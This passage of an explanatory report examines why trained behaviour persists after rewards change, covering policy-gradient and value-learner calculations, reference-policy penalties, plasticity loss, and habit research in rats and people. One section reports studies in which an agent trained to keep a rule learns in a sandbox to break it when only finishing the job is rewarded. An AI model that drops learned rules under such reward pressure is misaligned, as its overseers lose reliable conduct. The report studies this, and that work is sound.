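A value learner, by contrast, stores an estimate of the reward each action brings and uses these estimates to choose. After each try, it moves the estimate for that action a fraction α of the way towards the reward it received. If the estimate for A is 1 when the rewards stop, it is (1 − α)^n after n unrewarded tries. With α = 0.1, the estimate is 0.48 after 7 tries, 0.10 after 22 and 0.01 after 44. Psychological theories of conditioning use the same formula.

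The effect on behaviour depends on how the learner chooses. Suppose the odds of A are e^(6.9 × gap), where the gap is A's estimate minus B's, so that a gap of 1 gives odds of about 999 to 1. The probability of A then falls to 96% after 7 unrewarded tries, 66% after 22 and 52% after 44. The learner becomes indifferent between A and B, but zero rewards give it no reason to prefer B. If it instead always chooses the action with the higher estimate, it keeps choosing A forever, because (1 − α)^n shrinks but never reaches zero. It would do so even if B had started to earn a point, because it would never try B.

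Actor-critic methods combine a policy with a running estimate of the reward to expect in each situation. They update the policy according to how far each reward exceeds or falls short of that estimate. When A's reward drops from 1 to 0, the estimate takes time to adjust, and until it does, each use of A earns less than expected and makes A less likely. With α = 0.1, the shortfalls are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and add up to 10. But at p = 0.999, the update multiplies each shortfall by only 0.002 (taking the policy's step size as 1), so the log-odds of A fall from 6.91 to 6.89 and its probability stays at 99.9%.

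If the learner picks B during this period, the same shortfall pushes B down 999 times as hard. The two effects cancel exactly on average because the learner picks A 999 times as often. An outdated estimate therefore makes A slightly less likely in most runs and much more likely in a few, but doesn't cause the learner to systematically unlearn it.

### Waiting for B to appear

The exact gradient takes every action into account, but real training uses only the actions that the learner takes. A common method for language models draws a group of answers to the same request and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the probability of A is p = 0.999, a group of eight answers contains at least one B about 0.8% of the time (1 − 0.999^8). In the other 99.2% of groups, all eight answers are A and earn the same reward, so the group produces no gradient. The first B takes about 125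 groups to appear on average. In a training run that uses this request only 20 times, B has an 85% chance of never appearing.

When B does appear and earns the only point in its group, its reward of 1 is well above the group average of 1/8, so the push toward B is large. Over many groups, the average push is 7/8 of the exact gradient, so sampling hardly slows the average learner. But each training run has long stretches with no change and occasional jumps, rather than small steady changes, and it may end during one of those stretches. Some versions of the method also divide by the spread of rewards within the group, which makes a single B among eight answers count about three times as much.

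B appears sooner with larger groups. At p = 0.999, a group of 64 contains B about 6% of the time. Lowering p helps much more. At p = 0.9, even a group of eight contains B 57% of the time. If the developer has withdrawn the reward from both actions, group size makes no difference.

Identical rewards are most likely with automatic checks, which only pass or fail an answer. A reward model usually gives eight versions of A slightly different scores, so the gradient isn't zero. But that gradient favours some versions of A over others, which may not make B more likely.

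### The pull of the reference policy

Even unlimited training may leave some preference for A, if the developer uses the KL penalty that ties the policy to a reference policy. At the optimum, each action's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference policy multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, write this out for two actions. In terms of odds, it becomes

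odds of A = (reference odds of A) × e^((A's reward − B's reward)/β).

The reference policy acts as a prior, and the difference in reward has to be large enough relative to β to outweigh it. If the reference policy picks A over B with odds of 999 to 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy still picks A 87% of the time when B's reward is 0.5 higher. A and B are equally likely when B's reward is 0.69 higher, and the policy picks B 96% of the time when the difference is 1. With a β of 0.01, a difference of only 0.069 would make them equally likely.

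The penalty can also work against persistence. If the reference policy dates from before the learner acquired its preference, and picks A and B equally often, the penalty pulls the learner back towards an even split, so it can unlearn A even when both rewards are zero. At p = 0.999 and β = 0.1, this pull is at first about 69% as strong as that of a swapped reward of one point. The penalty's effect therefore depends heavily on which copy of the model the developer saves as the reference. If a second round of reward training starts from a model that already prefers A, and uses that model as its reference, the penalty pulls the learner towards that preference.

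This protection is useful when A is the behaviour a developer wants to keep. Brennan and colleagues expect that a heavier penalty for departing from a well-behaved reference policy would make good conduct harder to undo, but they haven't tested this.

### Traps with three or more actions

With two actions, a learner moves in the right direction from the start, however slowly, but with three it can move in the wrong direction first. Mei and colleagues gave an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, in which the learner starts by picking the worst action 94% of the time. If it initially picks the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, it comes close to the optimal policy within 100 updates. If it initially picks the best action 1% of the time and the second-best 5%, it needs more than 7,000 updates to escape from the second-best action.

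The difference comes from the rule for changing scores. At the start, the learner mostly picks the worst action, so the average reward is only about 0.15. The best action's reward is 0.85 above that average, and the second-best action's is 0.75 above it. In the slow case, the second-best action is five times as common as the best, so its score rises 4.4 times as fast. The learner soon picks it nearly always. By then the best action is very rare and its reward is only 0.1 higher, so its score hardly changes.

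Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping. If the learner still sometimes picks the worst action, the average reward can stay slightly below the 0.9 that the second-best action earns, so that action still looks better than average. Because its probability is near 1, its score can rise faster than the best action's, which deepens the trap. They cite a proof by Li and colleagues that ordinary policy gradient can take exponential time to escape, even with exact gradients.

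Adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the learner's choices are, can weaken such traps. In Mei and colleagues' analysis, the remaining error then shrinks exponentially with training instead of in proportion to 1/t, but the final policy is slightly different. In the A/B example, a bonus with weight 0.2 would stop the odds of choosing A over B at e^5, about 148 to 1, so the learner would keep trying B about 0.7% of the time. If B became the better action, the learner would detect the change sooner.

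Mei and Osband instead changed the gradient. They multiply each action's contribution by a factor that depends on how much better than average the action is and how rare it is. Rare, bad actions then contribute almost nothing, which removes the cause of the trap. They tested this on three actions with rewards of 1, 1 minus a gap, and 0, starting from a learner that picked the second-best action 94% of the time. As they narrowed the gap from 0.5 to 0.01, the time ordinary policy gradient took to escape grew faster than 1/gap, while the time with the modified gradient grew roughly in proportion to 1/gap.

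### Early experience and the ability to learn

A learned response can also persist because the network that computes the scores has lost some of its ability to learn. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this loss in a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They collected 100 data points, updated the agent 100,000 times on only those, and then resumed ordinary training. After almost a million new data points, the agent had still not recovered.

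Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would train an agent this way in practice, so they also tried a milder version, with nine updates for each new data point instead of one. That agent performed poorly too. They then gave its data to a freshly initialised network of the same design, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The data had contained enough information, but the old network had failed to learn from it. They call this primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

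To fix this, they periodically reinitialised part or all of the network while keeping the stored data. On a set of simulated control problems, this raised the average score of one algorithm from 501 to 656 and of another from 569 to 762 (the averages exclude the best and worst quarters of the results). The uncertainty ranges overlap for the first algorithm but not for the second. The reward stayed the same throughout these experiments, so they don't show that a network keeps following an old reward. But a network that can't use new evidence would probably also be slow to respond to a corrected reward.

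In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for a similar decline in language models. They studied loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn something new, as distinct from forgetting something old. They trained eight models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens, or pieces of text, in each of eight languages, then started again with the first language. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and measured how quickly its errors fell.

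The two smallest models became slower at learning Vietnamese after the first cycle. A model with 83 million parameters began to decline only after the seventh. The largest at first improved by more than 1.5%, because the other languages helped, and then declined. The decline began later in larger models, but not in proportion to their size, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues doubt that size alone can prevent it. They also found a decline when they trained on all the languages mixed together, without abrupt changes.

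These models learned to predict text and received no reward, and even the largest was tiny by current standards. The longest runs drew 240 billion tokens per language from pools of 100 billion, so repeated text may have contributed to the decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that several changes in the networks accompanied the decline, such as units that had stopped responding, but they found no single cause.

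### Learners that keep a record

A learner may also change slowly because it weights old and new evidence equally. Brennan and colleagues studied this with an agent that can either finish a job or keep to a rule when the two conflict. In an environment where people supply the rewards, the agent learns when to keep to the rule, a process they call socialisation. It then moves to a sandbox, a training environment that rewards only finishing the job.

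The main learner works by counting. In a situation where people always reward keeping to the rule, it breaks the rule with probability (1 + n)/(2 + m + n), where m is the number of times it has met the situation among people and n is the number of times it has met it in the sandbox. This probability reaches one half when n equals m, so it takes 1,000 sandbox exposures to offset 1,000 lessons from people. The first violation comes much earlier. It is more likely than not within 37 exposures after 1,000 lessons, and within 12 after 100 lessons, because the number of exposures needed grows only with the square root of m. The learner may therefore have already broken a rule that it still mostly follows.

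They compared this with a learner whose memory fades. After every exposure, it moves its probability a tenth of the way towards whichever action earned the reward, just as the value learner above moves its estimate. Its preference therefore reverses after at most seven sandbox exposures, however many lessons came before. This learner adapts better to a changing world, but good conduct it has learned can be undone just as easily.

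Brennan and colleagues found a similar contrast in small neural networks, which they trained on 144 situations. Each situation came up about 139 times among people and then 21 times in the sandbox. By the end, in situations where people never reward breaking the rule, the counting learner broke it 13% of the time. A network that learned to predict which action would earn the reward, and kept retraining on its whole history, broke it 12% of the time. When the same kind of network trained only on its newest observation, it broke the rule more than 97% of the time after three or four sandbox exposures per situation.

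A stored history preserves bad lessons as well. When training started in the sandbox, with about 14 exposures per situation, the network with a full history still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of training among people. The network without one was breaking it less than 10% of the time within about 30 rounds. These results are averages over five runs of very small networks, and Brennan and colleagues don't claim that deployed language models work the same way.

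### Shared parameters in large networks

The A/B calculation assumes that every situation has its own scores, so training in one situation doesn't affect the others. A neural network computes all its scores from the same weights, so an update in one situation also changes its behaviour in others. This can make change much faster. When Brennan and colleagues moved the network without a stored history from the sandbox to people, it needed only about 30 rounds to change its behaviour, with one situation per round. It can have met at most about 30 of the 144 situations, so it must have changed its behaviour in many that it had not met since the move. In a language model, B might be rare for one request but common for a similar one. Rewarding B for the second request could also make it more likely for the first.

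Shared weights don't guarantee a quick recovery. Mei and Osband trained a small network to give the same wrong answer for every image of a handwritten digit, for between 1 and 10,000 steps. They then gave it 10,000 steps of reward training, with one point for each correct answer. With ordinary policy gradient, the longer the initial training had lasted, the more errors the network still made at the end, even though they used Adam, an optimiser that enlarges steps when gradients are consistently small. With their modified gradient, the error rate was about the same however long the initial training had lasted.

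That modification can also fail when situations share parameters. Mei and Osband constructed a counterexample in which one parameter sets the probability of a risky action in two equally common situations. The action earns 10 points in one and loses 100 in the other, so the best policy is never to take it. Ordinary policy gradient learns this policy. The strictest form of the modified gradient ignores every action worse than average, so it discards most of the evidence about the large loss and converges to taking the risky action one time in eleven.

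Laroche and Tachet des Combes's theorem that n updates take at least n to undo also assumes that any two parameter settings that produce the same policy have the same gradients. Large networks violate this assumption, because many different parameter settings can produce the same probabilities but respond differently to the next update. Two language models that both pick A 99.9% of the time may therefore need very different amounts of training before they pick B.

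## Habits in animals and people after the outcome loses its value

The learner in the A/B calculations could adjust to a changed reward only through further training. A rat that presses a lever for food may be able to adjust without it. If the rat presses because it expects the food and wants it, it can stop as soon as it no longer wants the food. If the sight of the lever triggers pressing by habit, the rat will keep pressing. Both kinds of pressing look the same while the rat wants the food, so psychologists tell them apart by making the food worthless to the rat, a method called outcome devaluation.

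### How the devaluation test works

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the test with rats around 1980. Smith and Graybiel (2014) describe its usual form in *Investigating habits*. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever that delivers food. Then, away from the lever, it eats the same food and receives lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick, so it comes to dislike the food. When the rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, the experimenters count its presses and compare the count with that of rats that had the same training but still like the food.

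The rat has never pressed the lever and then felt sick, so nothing has punished the pressing. To press less, it has to combine two facts it learned separately: the lever brings this food, and this food is now bad. A rat that has learned only to press when it sees the lever can't do this.

The lever gives no food during the test because a rat that pressed and got food it now dislikes would learn to press less, even if its pressing had been pure habit. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports that, in the test without food, rats with an aversion to the food pressed as much as rats without one. Once the lever delivered food again, the rats with the aversion pressed less, unless they had received a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor. Even in the test without food, the rats with the aversion visited the food tray less often, which confirmed that the devaluation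 had worked.

Any rat that gets no food for pressing will press less over time through extinction, so only the difference between the two groups of rats is informative. People, however, can be told what is happening. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) had people play for gold and silver coins, then warned them that the game would continue but no longer display the results. After four such trials, the experimenters announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind were worth nothing. Any change in behaviour after the announcement was therefore unlikely to be a reaction to the missing results. Every choice cost one cent, so anyone who kept playing for the worthless coins lost money.

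Gillan and colleagues point out that such tests can't show whether a person or animal that keeps responding has a strong habit or is poor at goal-directed action. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, often keep responding for devalued outcomes. Many researchers took this as a sign of unusually strong habits, but it could also mean that these people have more trouble overriding ordinary ones.

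### Overtraining in rats

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 food rewards by pressing with rats that had earned 500. After the devaluation, the rats with less training pressed less than rats that still liked the food, but the rats with more training pressed about as often as their own comparison group. This result became the standard evidence that repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

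Smith and Graybiel explain that habit formation depends on the reward schedule as well as on repetition. On a ratio schedule, food arrives after a certain number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a varying length of time, and the next press collects it. If food becomes available once a minute on average, a rat that presses 20 times a minute collects nearly all of it, so pressing 60 times a minute earns hardly any more. Effort and food are only loosely connected on this schedule, and rats can form habits without extended training.

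A conspicuous cue may also speed up habit formation. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, a lever slid into the box at the start of each trial. Rats adjusted their pressing to the food's value after one training session, but stopped doing so within a few more sessions. The experiment used only 13 rats.

Extended training can make one of an animal's responses habitual while others still change with the reward's value. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* measured three behaviours in the same mice. After long training, the mice kept pressing the lever for a devalued reward, but they licked less and checked the food tray less often. It is therefore more accurate to describe a particular response as habitual than to describe the whole animal that way.

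### Two actions and two foods

Other rats stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) describes a 1985 experiment in which Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla extensively trained rats to perform two actions that each earned a different food. The researchers then paired one of the foods with a toxin and tested the rats without giving them any food for either action. The rats cut back only on the action that had earned the food paired with the toxin, so they must have remembered which action produced which food.

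*On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports a similar result with alcohol. The experimenters let rats drink either alcohol or a sugar solution before the test, assuming that rats want less alcohol when they have just had some. On average, the rats pressed less for alcohol if they had just drunk it, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. But individual rats differed greatly, with some becoming less sensitive to the devaluation after more training and others becoming more sensitive.

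One explanation for the contrast with Adams's result is that a rat with two actions keeps learning what each one brings. A rat that steadily presses a single lever rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press. With two actions, the rat stops doing one while it does the other, so it keeps observing what happens with and without each. Ratio schedules, like the one in the alcohol experiment, may have a similar effect because the rat gets more food the more it responds.

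A rat that keeps pressing for spoiled food may still know that the lever produced it. Eder and Dignath cite an experiment by Coutureau and Killcross, who temporarily switched off part of the prefrontal cortex in overtrained rats and found that their pressing became sensitive to the food's value again. The rats had kept the knowledge needed for goal-directed action through the extra training, but something in the brain had prevented it from controlling their behaviour.

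Even when devaluation makes rats press a lever less, they usually don't stop completely. Researchers have often taken the remaining presses as a sign of partial habit, but Eder and Dignath give two other possible reasons. The rat may be checking whether the lever still delivers nothing, or it may not have come to dislike the food completely. In the standard procedure, a rat can refuse the food before the aversion is complete. Colwill and Rescorla tested this with a cue that signalled sugar solution and made rats work harder for it. The cue still had this effect after the standard procedure, but not when the experimenters instead squirted the solution into the rats' mouths before making them sick. So whether an experimenter sees a habit can depend on the strength of the devaluation.

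### Snacks, shocks and coins

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the first experiment in which extra training appeared to produce habits in people. Participants saw abstract images, each of which signalled that a certain key would earn M&Ms or Fritos. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Each then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and returned to the keys, which now earned nothing. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

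This design closely copies the rat experiments, but the groups differed in more than the amount of training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports that, according to Tricomi, participants received the full instructions only on the first day. These told them they could press as often or as little as they liked. The one-day group read them on the day of the test, and the three-day group two days before it. The participants also lay in a brain scanner, which is noisy and possibly stressful, and stress may favour habits.

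Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in people through extra training, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment, and failed each time. In the table, the Bayes factor measures how much better the results fit a model in which training makes no difference to the effect of devaluation than one in which it does. Values above 1 favour the first model, but values between 1 and about 3 are only weak evidence for it.

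| Experiment | Participants | What they worked for | Less training | More training | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Avoiding a shock | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue | 1.8 |
| 1B | 72 | Avoiding a loud noise | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue | 0.7 |
| 2 | 43 | Points | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue | 4.0 |
| 3A | 64 | M&Ms and Fritos | 2 sessions in 1 day | 12 sessions over 3 days | 4.0 |
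| 3B | 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | 1 session in 1 day | 6 sessions over 3 days | 3.7 |

In experiment 1A, a rectangle on the left or right of the screen warned of a shock to that wrist, and pressing the matching pedal within three-quarters of a second prevented it. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that no more shocks would come there. People cut their responses for that wrist by 74% and for the other by 2%. They could have done this by ignoring one side of the screen, so experiment 1B put its cues in the centre. It also used a noise in one ear instead of a shock, and devalued it by removing an earpiece. This experiment came closest to finding an effect of training. The group with 48 trials per cue differed from the group with 4, but the group with 96, which should have had the strongest habit, did not.

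In experiment 2, each person learned some cues over three days and others on the last day only, so differences between people couldn't hide an effect of training. Participants heard that a stock-market crash had made some coins costly to collect, then had one second to respond to each cue. They were equally good at not responding to cues for those coins whether they had seen a cue 160 times or 32 times.

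Experiments 3A, in New York, and 3B, in Amsterdam, followed Tricomi's procedure closely but without the scanner. In New York, the three-day group pressed about 8,600 times in training and the one-day group about 1,900. After eating one snack until they'd had enough, both groups pressed less for it and slightly more for the other. The difference between these changes was 0.66 presses per second in the one-day group and 0.84 in the three-day group, so extra training, if anything, made people slightly more sensitive to the snack's value. In Amsterdam, the corresponding differences were 1.41 and 1.39.

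The Amsterdam participants also took a faster test in which they had to press only for the snack they still preferred. Out of 27 chances for each snack, they pressed about 22 times for the preferred one and fewer than 3 times for the other, with no difference between the training groups. People with more training were more likely to report pressing without having to remember to do so. Pressing may have begun to feel more automatic to them, but this didn't affect how well they could stop.

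These experiments are good evidence that a few days of practice don't reliably produce habits that a devaluation test can detect. If Tricomi's effect had been as large as first reported, eight people per group would have been enough to find it most of the time, and each replication had at least 24. But the experiments don't show that people fail to form habits. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which new everyday habits took an average of 66 days to form, with a range of 18 to 254. All five experiments also gave people more than one cue or response to track, and a similar setup had kept Colwill and Rescorla's rats goal-directed.

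### Whether people still wanted the food

Pool and colleagues later repeated Tricomi's experiment at several laboratories, and Gera and colleagues repeated it inside a scanner. In both studies, the one-day and three-day groups cut their pressing for the devalued snack by similar amounts. But when both teams sorted individuals by how much their pressing had changed, they found that most people in both groups had hardly adjusted it. They concluded that one day of the task is enough to create a habit, so two more days have no further effect.

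Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation: many of these people still wanted the snack. They did not have to eat what they earned during the test and could save it for later. Some may have stopped eating early because they felt watched, or kept pressing because they were bored. These people would be acting towards a goal, but researchers would classify their behaviour as a habit.

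There is independent evidence that people's plans to use a reward later affect whether they work for it. Eder and Dignath trained people to press keys for two lemonades and then spoiled one with a bad-tasting additive. When people had to drink what they earned straight after each block of the test, images associated with the spoiled lemonade no longer prompted them to press for it. When they could take their earnings home in bottles, the images lost their effect in the first block but regained it in the second. In another experiment, smokers who had just had a cigarette kept working for more, and Eder and Dignath note that smokers know the craving will return.

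Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that added to participants' pay, so that they could devalue a reward more thoroughly. After the training, they told participants that either the diamonds or the gold bars would now reduce their pay. Of the 107 people analysed, 71 clearly adjusted their pressing. The other 36 were less sensitive to the change, though most of them also adjusted somewhat. This less sensitive group included 44% of the people who trained for one day and 23% of those who trained for three. If training had produced habits, the three-day percentage should have been higher than the one-day percentage.

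They also asked people how pleasant they found each reward after the announcement and before the test. People who rated the good reward further above the bad one tended to adjust their pressing more, with a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean that the two measures put people in exactly the same order. They reanalysed the earlier data and found the same pattern, with correlations of 0.20 in Pool's and 0.28 in Gera's. How much people's hunger had fallen made no difference.

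This evidence makes it hard to argue that most people in the snack experiments were acting from habit, but it doesn't establish what each person was doing. Correlations of this size leave most of the variation between people unexplained, although imprecise ratings would make any real connection look weaker than it is. People in the new experiment gave their ratings before the test, so their pressing can't have influenced the ratings. But inattention might lead people both to miss the announcement and to press carelessly. The new experiment also changed the reward and the method of devaluation together, and it had no comparison group that ate snacks. A reward that costs money is worse than a worthless one, so it gives people a stronger reason to overcome any habit.

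The method of sorting people is also flawed, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found in their own data. It uses the change in a person's pressing, so someone who hardly pressed during training can't change much. Some people who never pressed for the devalued reward in the test were still put in the less sensitive group.

When people can take their time on a test, it is hard to tell whether they formed a habit and overrode it or never formed one. Hardwick and colleagues limited how long people had to prepare a response. Participants learned which key went with each of four images, in a single session or over four days, and then had to learn new keys for two of them. Those who practised for four days pressed the old key by mistake more often than those who had one session, but only when they had very little time to prepare. Luque and colleagues found that people were slower to give a correct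 response when it involved a devalued outcome, and this delay grew with training.

Practice therefore leaves people with a tendency to repeat the old response. However, Hardwick's experiment changed which key was correct but not the value of the outcome, so it measures how strongly an image triggers an old movement and doesn't show that people stop caring what the movement achieves. Eder and Dignath suggest that holding back a habitual response takes effort, which people make only when the outcome is bad enough to justify it. This would explain why a mild devaluation, such as eating too many M&Ms, often leaves behaviour unchanged while a strong one stops it.

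### Popcorn, gyms and handwashing

Everyday habits develop over years, longer than any laboratory experiment can train them. In 2011 David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, even though they didn't like it. People without this habit ate less of the stale popcorn. When the experiment was repeated in a meeting room, people who usually ate popcorn at the cinema also ate less of it when it was stale.

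This devaluation experiment tested a habit that already existed, and in one respect it was a harder test than the one with rats, because the cinema-goers tasted the bad popcorn at every mouthful and kept eating. The experimenters couldn't assign the habit at random, though, and relied on people's own reports of it. The familiar surroundings evidently mattered, because if regular popcorn eaters were simply less fussy, they should have eaten the stale popcorn in the meeting room too. Thrailkill and Bouton (2014), in *Contextual control of instrumental actions and habits*, note a related effect in rats, whose learned responses weaken outside the place where they learned them.

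In *What Can Machine Learning Teach Us about Habit Formation?* (2023), Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues looked for habits in over 12 million observations of gym attendance and over 40 million of handwashing by hospital staff. For each person, they trained a model to predict the behaviour from its circumstances, such as the day of the week or the time since the last visit. They counted a habit as formed when the person's behaviour had become about as predictable as it would get. Gym habits typically took months to form, and handwashing habits took weeks.

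Behaviour can be predictable and still depend on its outcome. A person who goes to the gym every Tuesday because it is their only free evening is highly predictable but may be entirely goal-directed. In the study, people with more predictable attendance responded less to a programme that encouraged gym visits. Habit would produce this result, but people who already go as often as they want to would also respond less.

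Studies that pay people to exercise test more directly what happens when a reward ends. In *Incentives to Exercise* (2009), Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy paid students to visit a gym several times over about a month. After the payments stopped, these students still went more often than students who hadn't received them, and the difference came mainly from those who had rarely gone before. Dan Acland and Matthew Levy later found a similar increase, but much of it disappeared over the winter break.

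The paid students' higher attendance after the payments ended counts as persistence as this report uses the term, because the unpaid students show how often people go without having been paid. But it may not be habit. The paid students may have discovered that they enjoyed exercise, become fit enough to find it less unpleasant, or made friends at the gym. In each case, they would be going for an outcome they valued, and would stop if it lost its value. A devaluation test could distinguish these explanations from habit, but it is hard to make fitness worthless to someone. The decline over the winter break doesn't settle the question either, because a break interrupts both the routine and the enjoyment that may have sustained it.

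### Persistence that need not be habit

Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that people can keep using a practised method even when their goal hasn't changed and a shorter method would achieve it. He asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, a person can get 100 units by filling the largest jar, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the smallest twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). The same method solved several problems in a row. Luchins then gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The old method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does filling the first jar and pouring off enough to fill the smallest (23 − 3 = 20). Most people who had practised the long method used it again, while people without the practice usually found the short one.

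People have some reason to reuse the long method, since it has worked every time, it still gives the right answer, and looking for something better takes effort. Another problem was more revealing. Its jars held 28, 76 and 3 units, and the target was 25. The long method gives 42, so only the short one works (28 − 3 = 25), yet many of the practised people failed to solve it. They still wanted the right answer and could see that they didn't have it, so they weren't ignoring the outcome, as people acting from habit do. Practice had apparently narrowed the methods they considered. But habit may have played a part if seeing three jars brought the old method to mind before they had thought about the problem.

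*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes a different kind of persistence. They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, where teachers had to stay late when parents did not collect their children on time. After a few weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Lateness rose, eventually to about twice its earlier level, and stayed high after the centres removed the fine about three months later. The four centres without a fine saw no such change, so they serve as the fresh learner in the definition of persistence.

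Habit may explain why parents kept arriving late after the day-care centres removed the fine, since weeks of lateness may have settled them into a later routine. But it doesn't explain why lateness rose when the fine made it more expensive. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine changed how parents understood the arrangement. Before it, being late meant imposing on a teacher's goodwill. The fine turned the extra time into a service with a price, and removing the fine made that service free without restoring the sense of obligation. Parents may also have learned from the small fine that the centres had no harsher penalty in mind. In either case, they would have kept arriving late because of what they now believed about lateness, which removing the fine didn't change.

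## Theories of habit and the mathematics they share with trained models

Adams's rats stopped adjusting their lever pressing to the food's value after long training, but Colwill and Rescorla's rats, which had two actions and two foods, kept adjusting. Theories of habit are meant to explain both results. They differ mainly on what practice stores: an estimate of how good an action is, a bare tendency to repeat it, or a prediction of where it leads. Each implies different behaviour when the food loses its value. Some theories also use the same equations as language-model training, with different names for the terms.

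### Stored values and planning

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes that the brain evaluates actions in two ways at once. A habit system stores one number for each action, an estimate of the reward that will eventually follow. A planning system stores what each action leads to and works out the action's value when a choice comes up.

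The stored numbers change through prediction errors. A prediction error is the difference between what an action brought and what the learner expected. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the standard rule:

prediction error = reward + γ × (best stored value in the next situation) − stored value of the action

new stored value = old stored value + α × prediction error

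Here α sets the speed of learning, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The value learner in the A/B example used the same rule, without a next situation. Many neuroscientists think dopamine cells in the midbrain signal this error, because they respond to unexpected rewards and later to the cues that predict them.

Suppose a rat presses a lever, food drops into a tray, and the rat goes to the tray and eats. If the food is worth 1 and we ignore γ, both actions end up with a stored value of 1. The rat then eats the same food in another cage and becomes sick. The rule updates only the action the rat has just taken, so the lever's value is still 1. That value also doesn't record which food it stands for. A rat that relies on it will press as before.

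If the lever now delivers the spoiled food, worth 0, the lever's stored value starts to fall after the tray's. With α = 0.1, the first press produces no error, because it leads to a tray whose value is still 1. Eating then lowers the tray's value to 0.9, and the second press lowers the lever's to 0.99. After ten such meals, the tray's value is 0.35 and the lever's is still 0.74.

In the theory, the more certain system sets the value of each action. Planning is more certain early in training, because each new experience immediately informs every estimate that depends on it. But Daw and colleagues assume that each step of planning adds error. They also assume that the world may change, which makes old experience less relevant and leaves both systems somewhat uncertain however long training lasts. After long training with one lever, the stored value of pressing becomes the more certain estimate.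 Going to the tray is one step closer to the food, so planning involves less error and stays in control of that action. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less recent experience of each action. This adds more uncertainty to stored values than to planning, so planning keeps control of both actions.

Simulations of this model reproduced Adams's result and Colwill and Rescorla's. The model also fits the effects of brain damage. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region that researchers associate with habit, keep adjusting to the food's value even after long training. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to the food's value. But Daw and colleagues tried to match the pattern of results, not the actual rates of pressing. The advantage of stored values late in training also depends on their assumption about errors in planning.

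Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, argue that animals shift from planning to habit because planning takes time. They assume that planning gives the right answer, but that the animal could be earning rewards during that time. The animal therefore plans only if the expected benefit of knowing an action's exact value exceeds its average rate of reward multiplied by the planning time.

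In an invented example, a rat's stored estimates give grooming a value of 0.5. Pressing a lever has a 75% chance of being worth 1.0 and a 25% chance of being worth 0.2. Pressing is worth 0.8 on average, so without planning the rat would press. Planning would reveal the exact value, which would change the rat's choice only if it were 0.2, because grooming would then be better by 0.3. The expected benefit of planning is therefore 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. If planning takes two seconds and the rat could otherwise receive 0.02 of reward per second, it gives up 0.04, which is less than the benefit, so planning is worthwhile. At 0.05 per second it would give up 0.10, which is more than the benefit. As training continues, the estimate for pressing narrows until no plausible value would change the choice, and the benefit of planning falls to zero.

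The rat calculates the benefit of planning from its stored estimates alone. Sickness in another cage doesn't change those estimates, so it gives an overtrained rat no reason to start planning. If two actions are equally good, though, their estimates overlap no matter how long training lasts, so planning stays worthwhile. Keramati and colleagues also point out that rats in T-shaped mazes pause at the junction and look both ways, but do so less with practice.

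De Wit and colleagues' failures to produce habits in people are weak evidence against either theory, because none of their experiments was as simple as pressing a single lever. But a theory that predicts habits only in very simple tasks is also hard to test on people.

### Repetition without values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, dropped the stored value. In their model, a habit grows stronger when the animal performs the action, whether or not a reward follows. A simple rule of this kind is:

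change in habit strength = α × (action − current strength)

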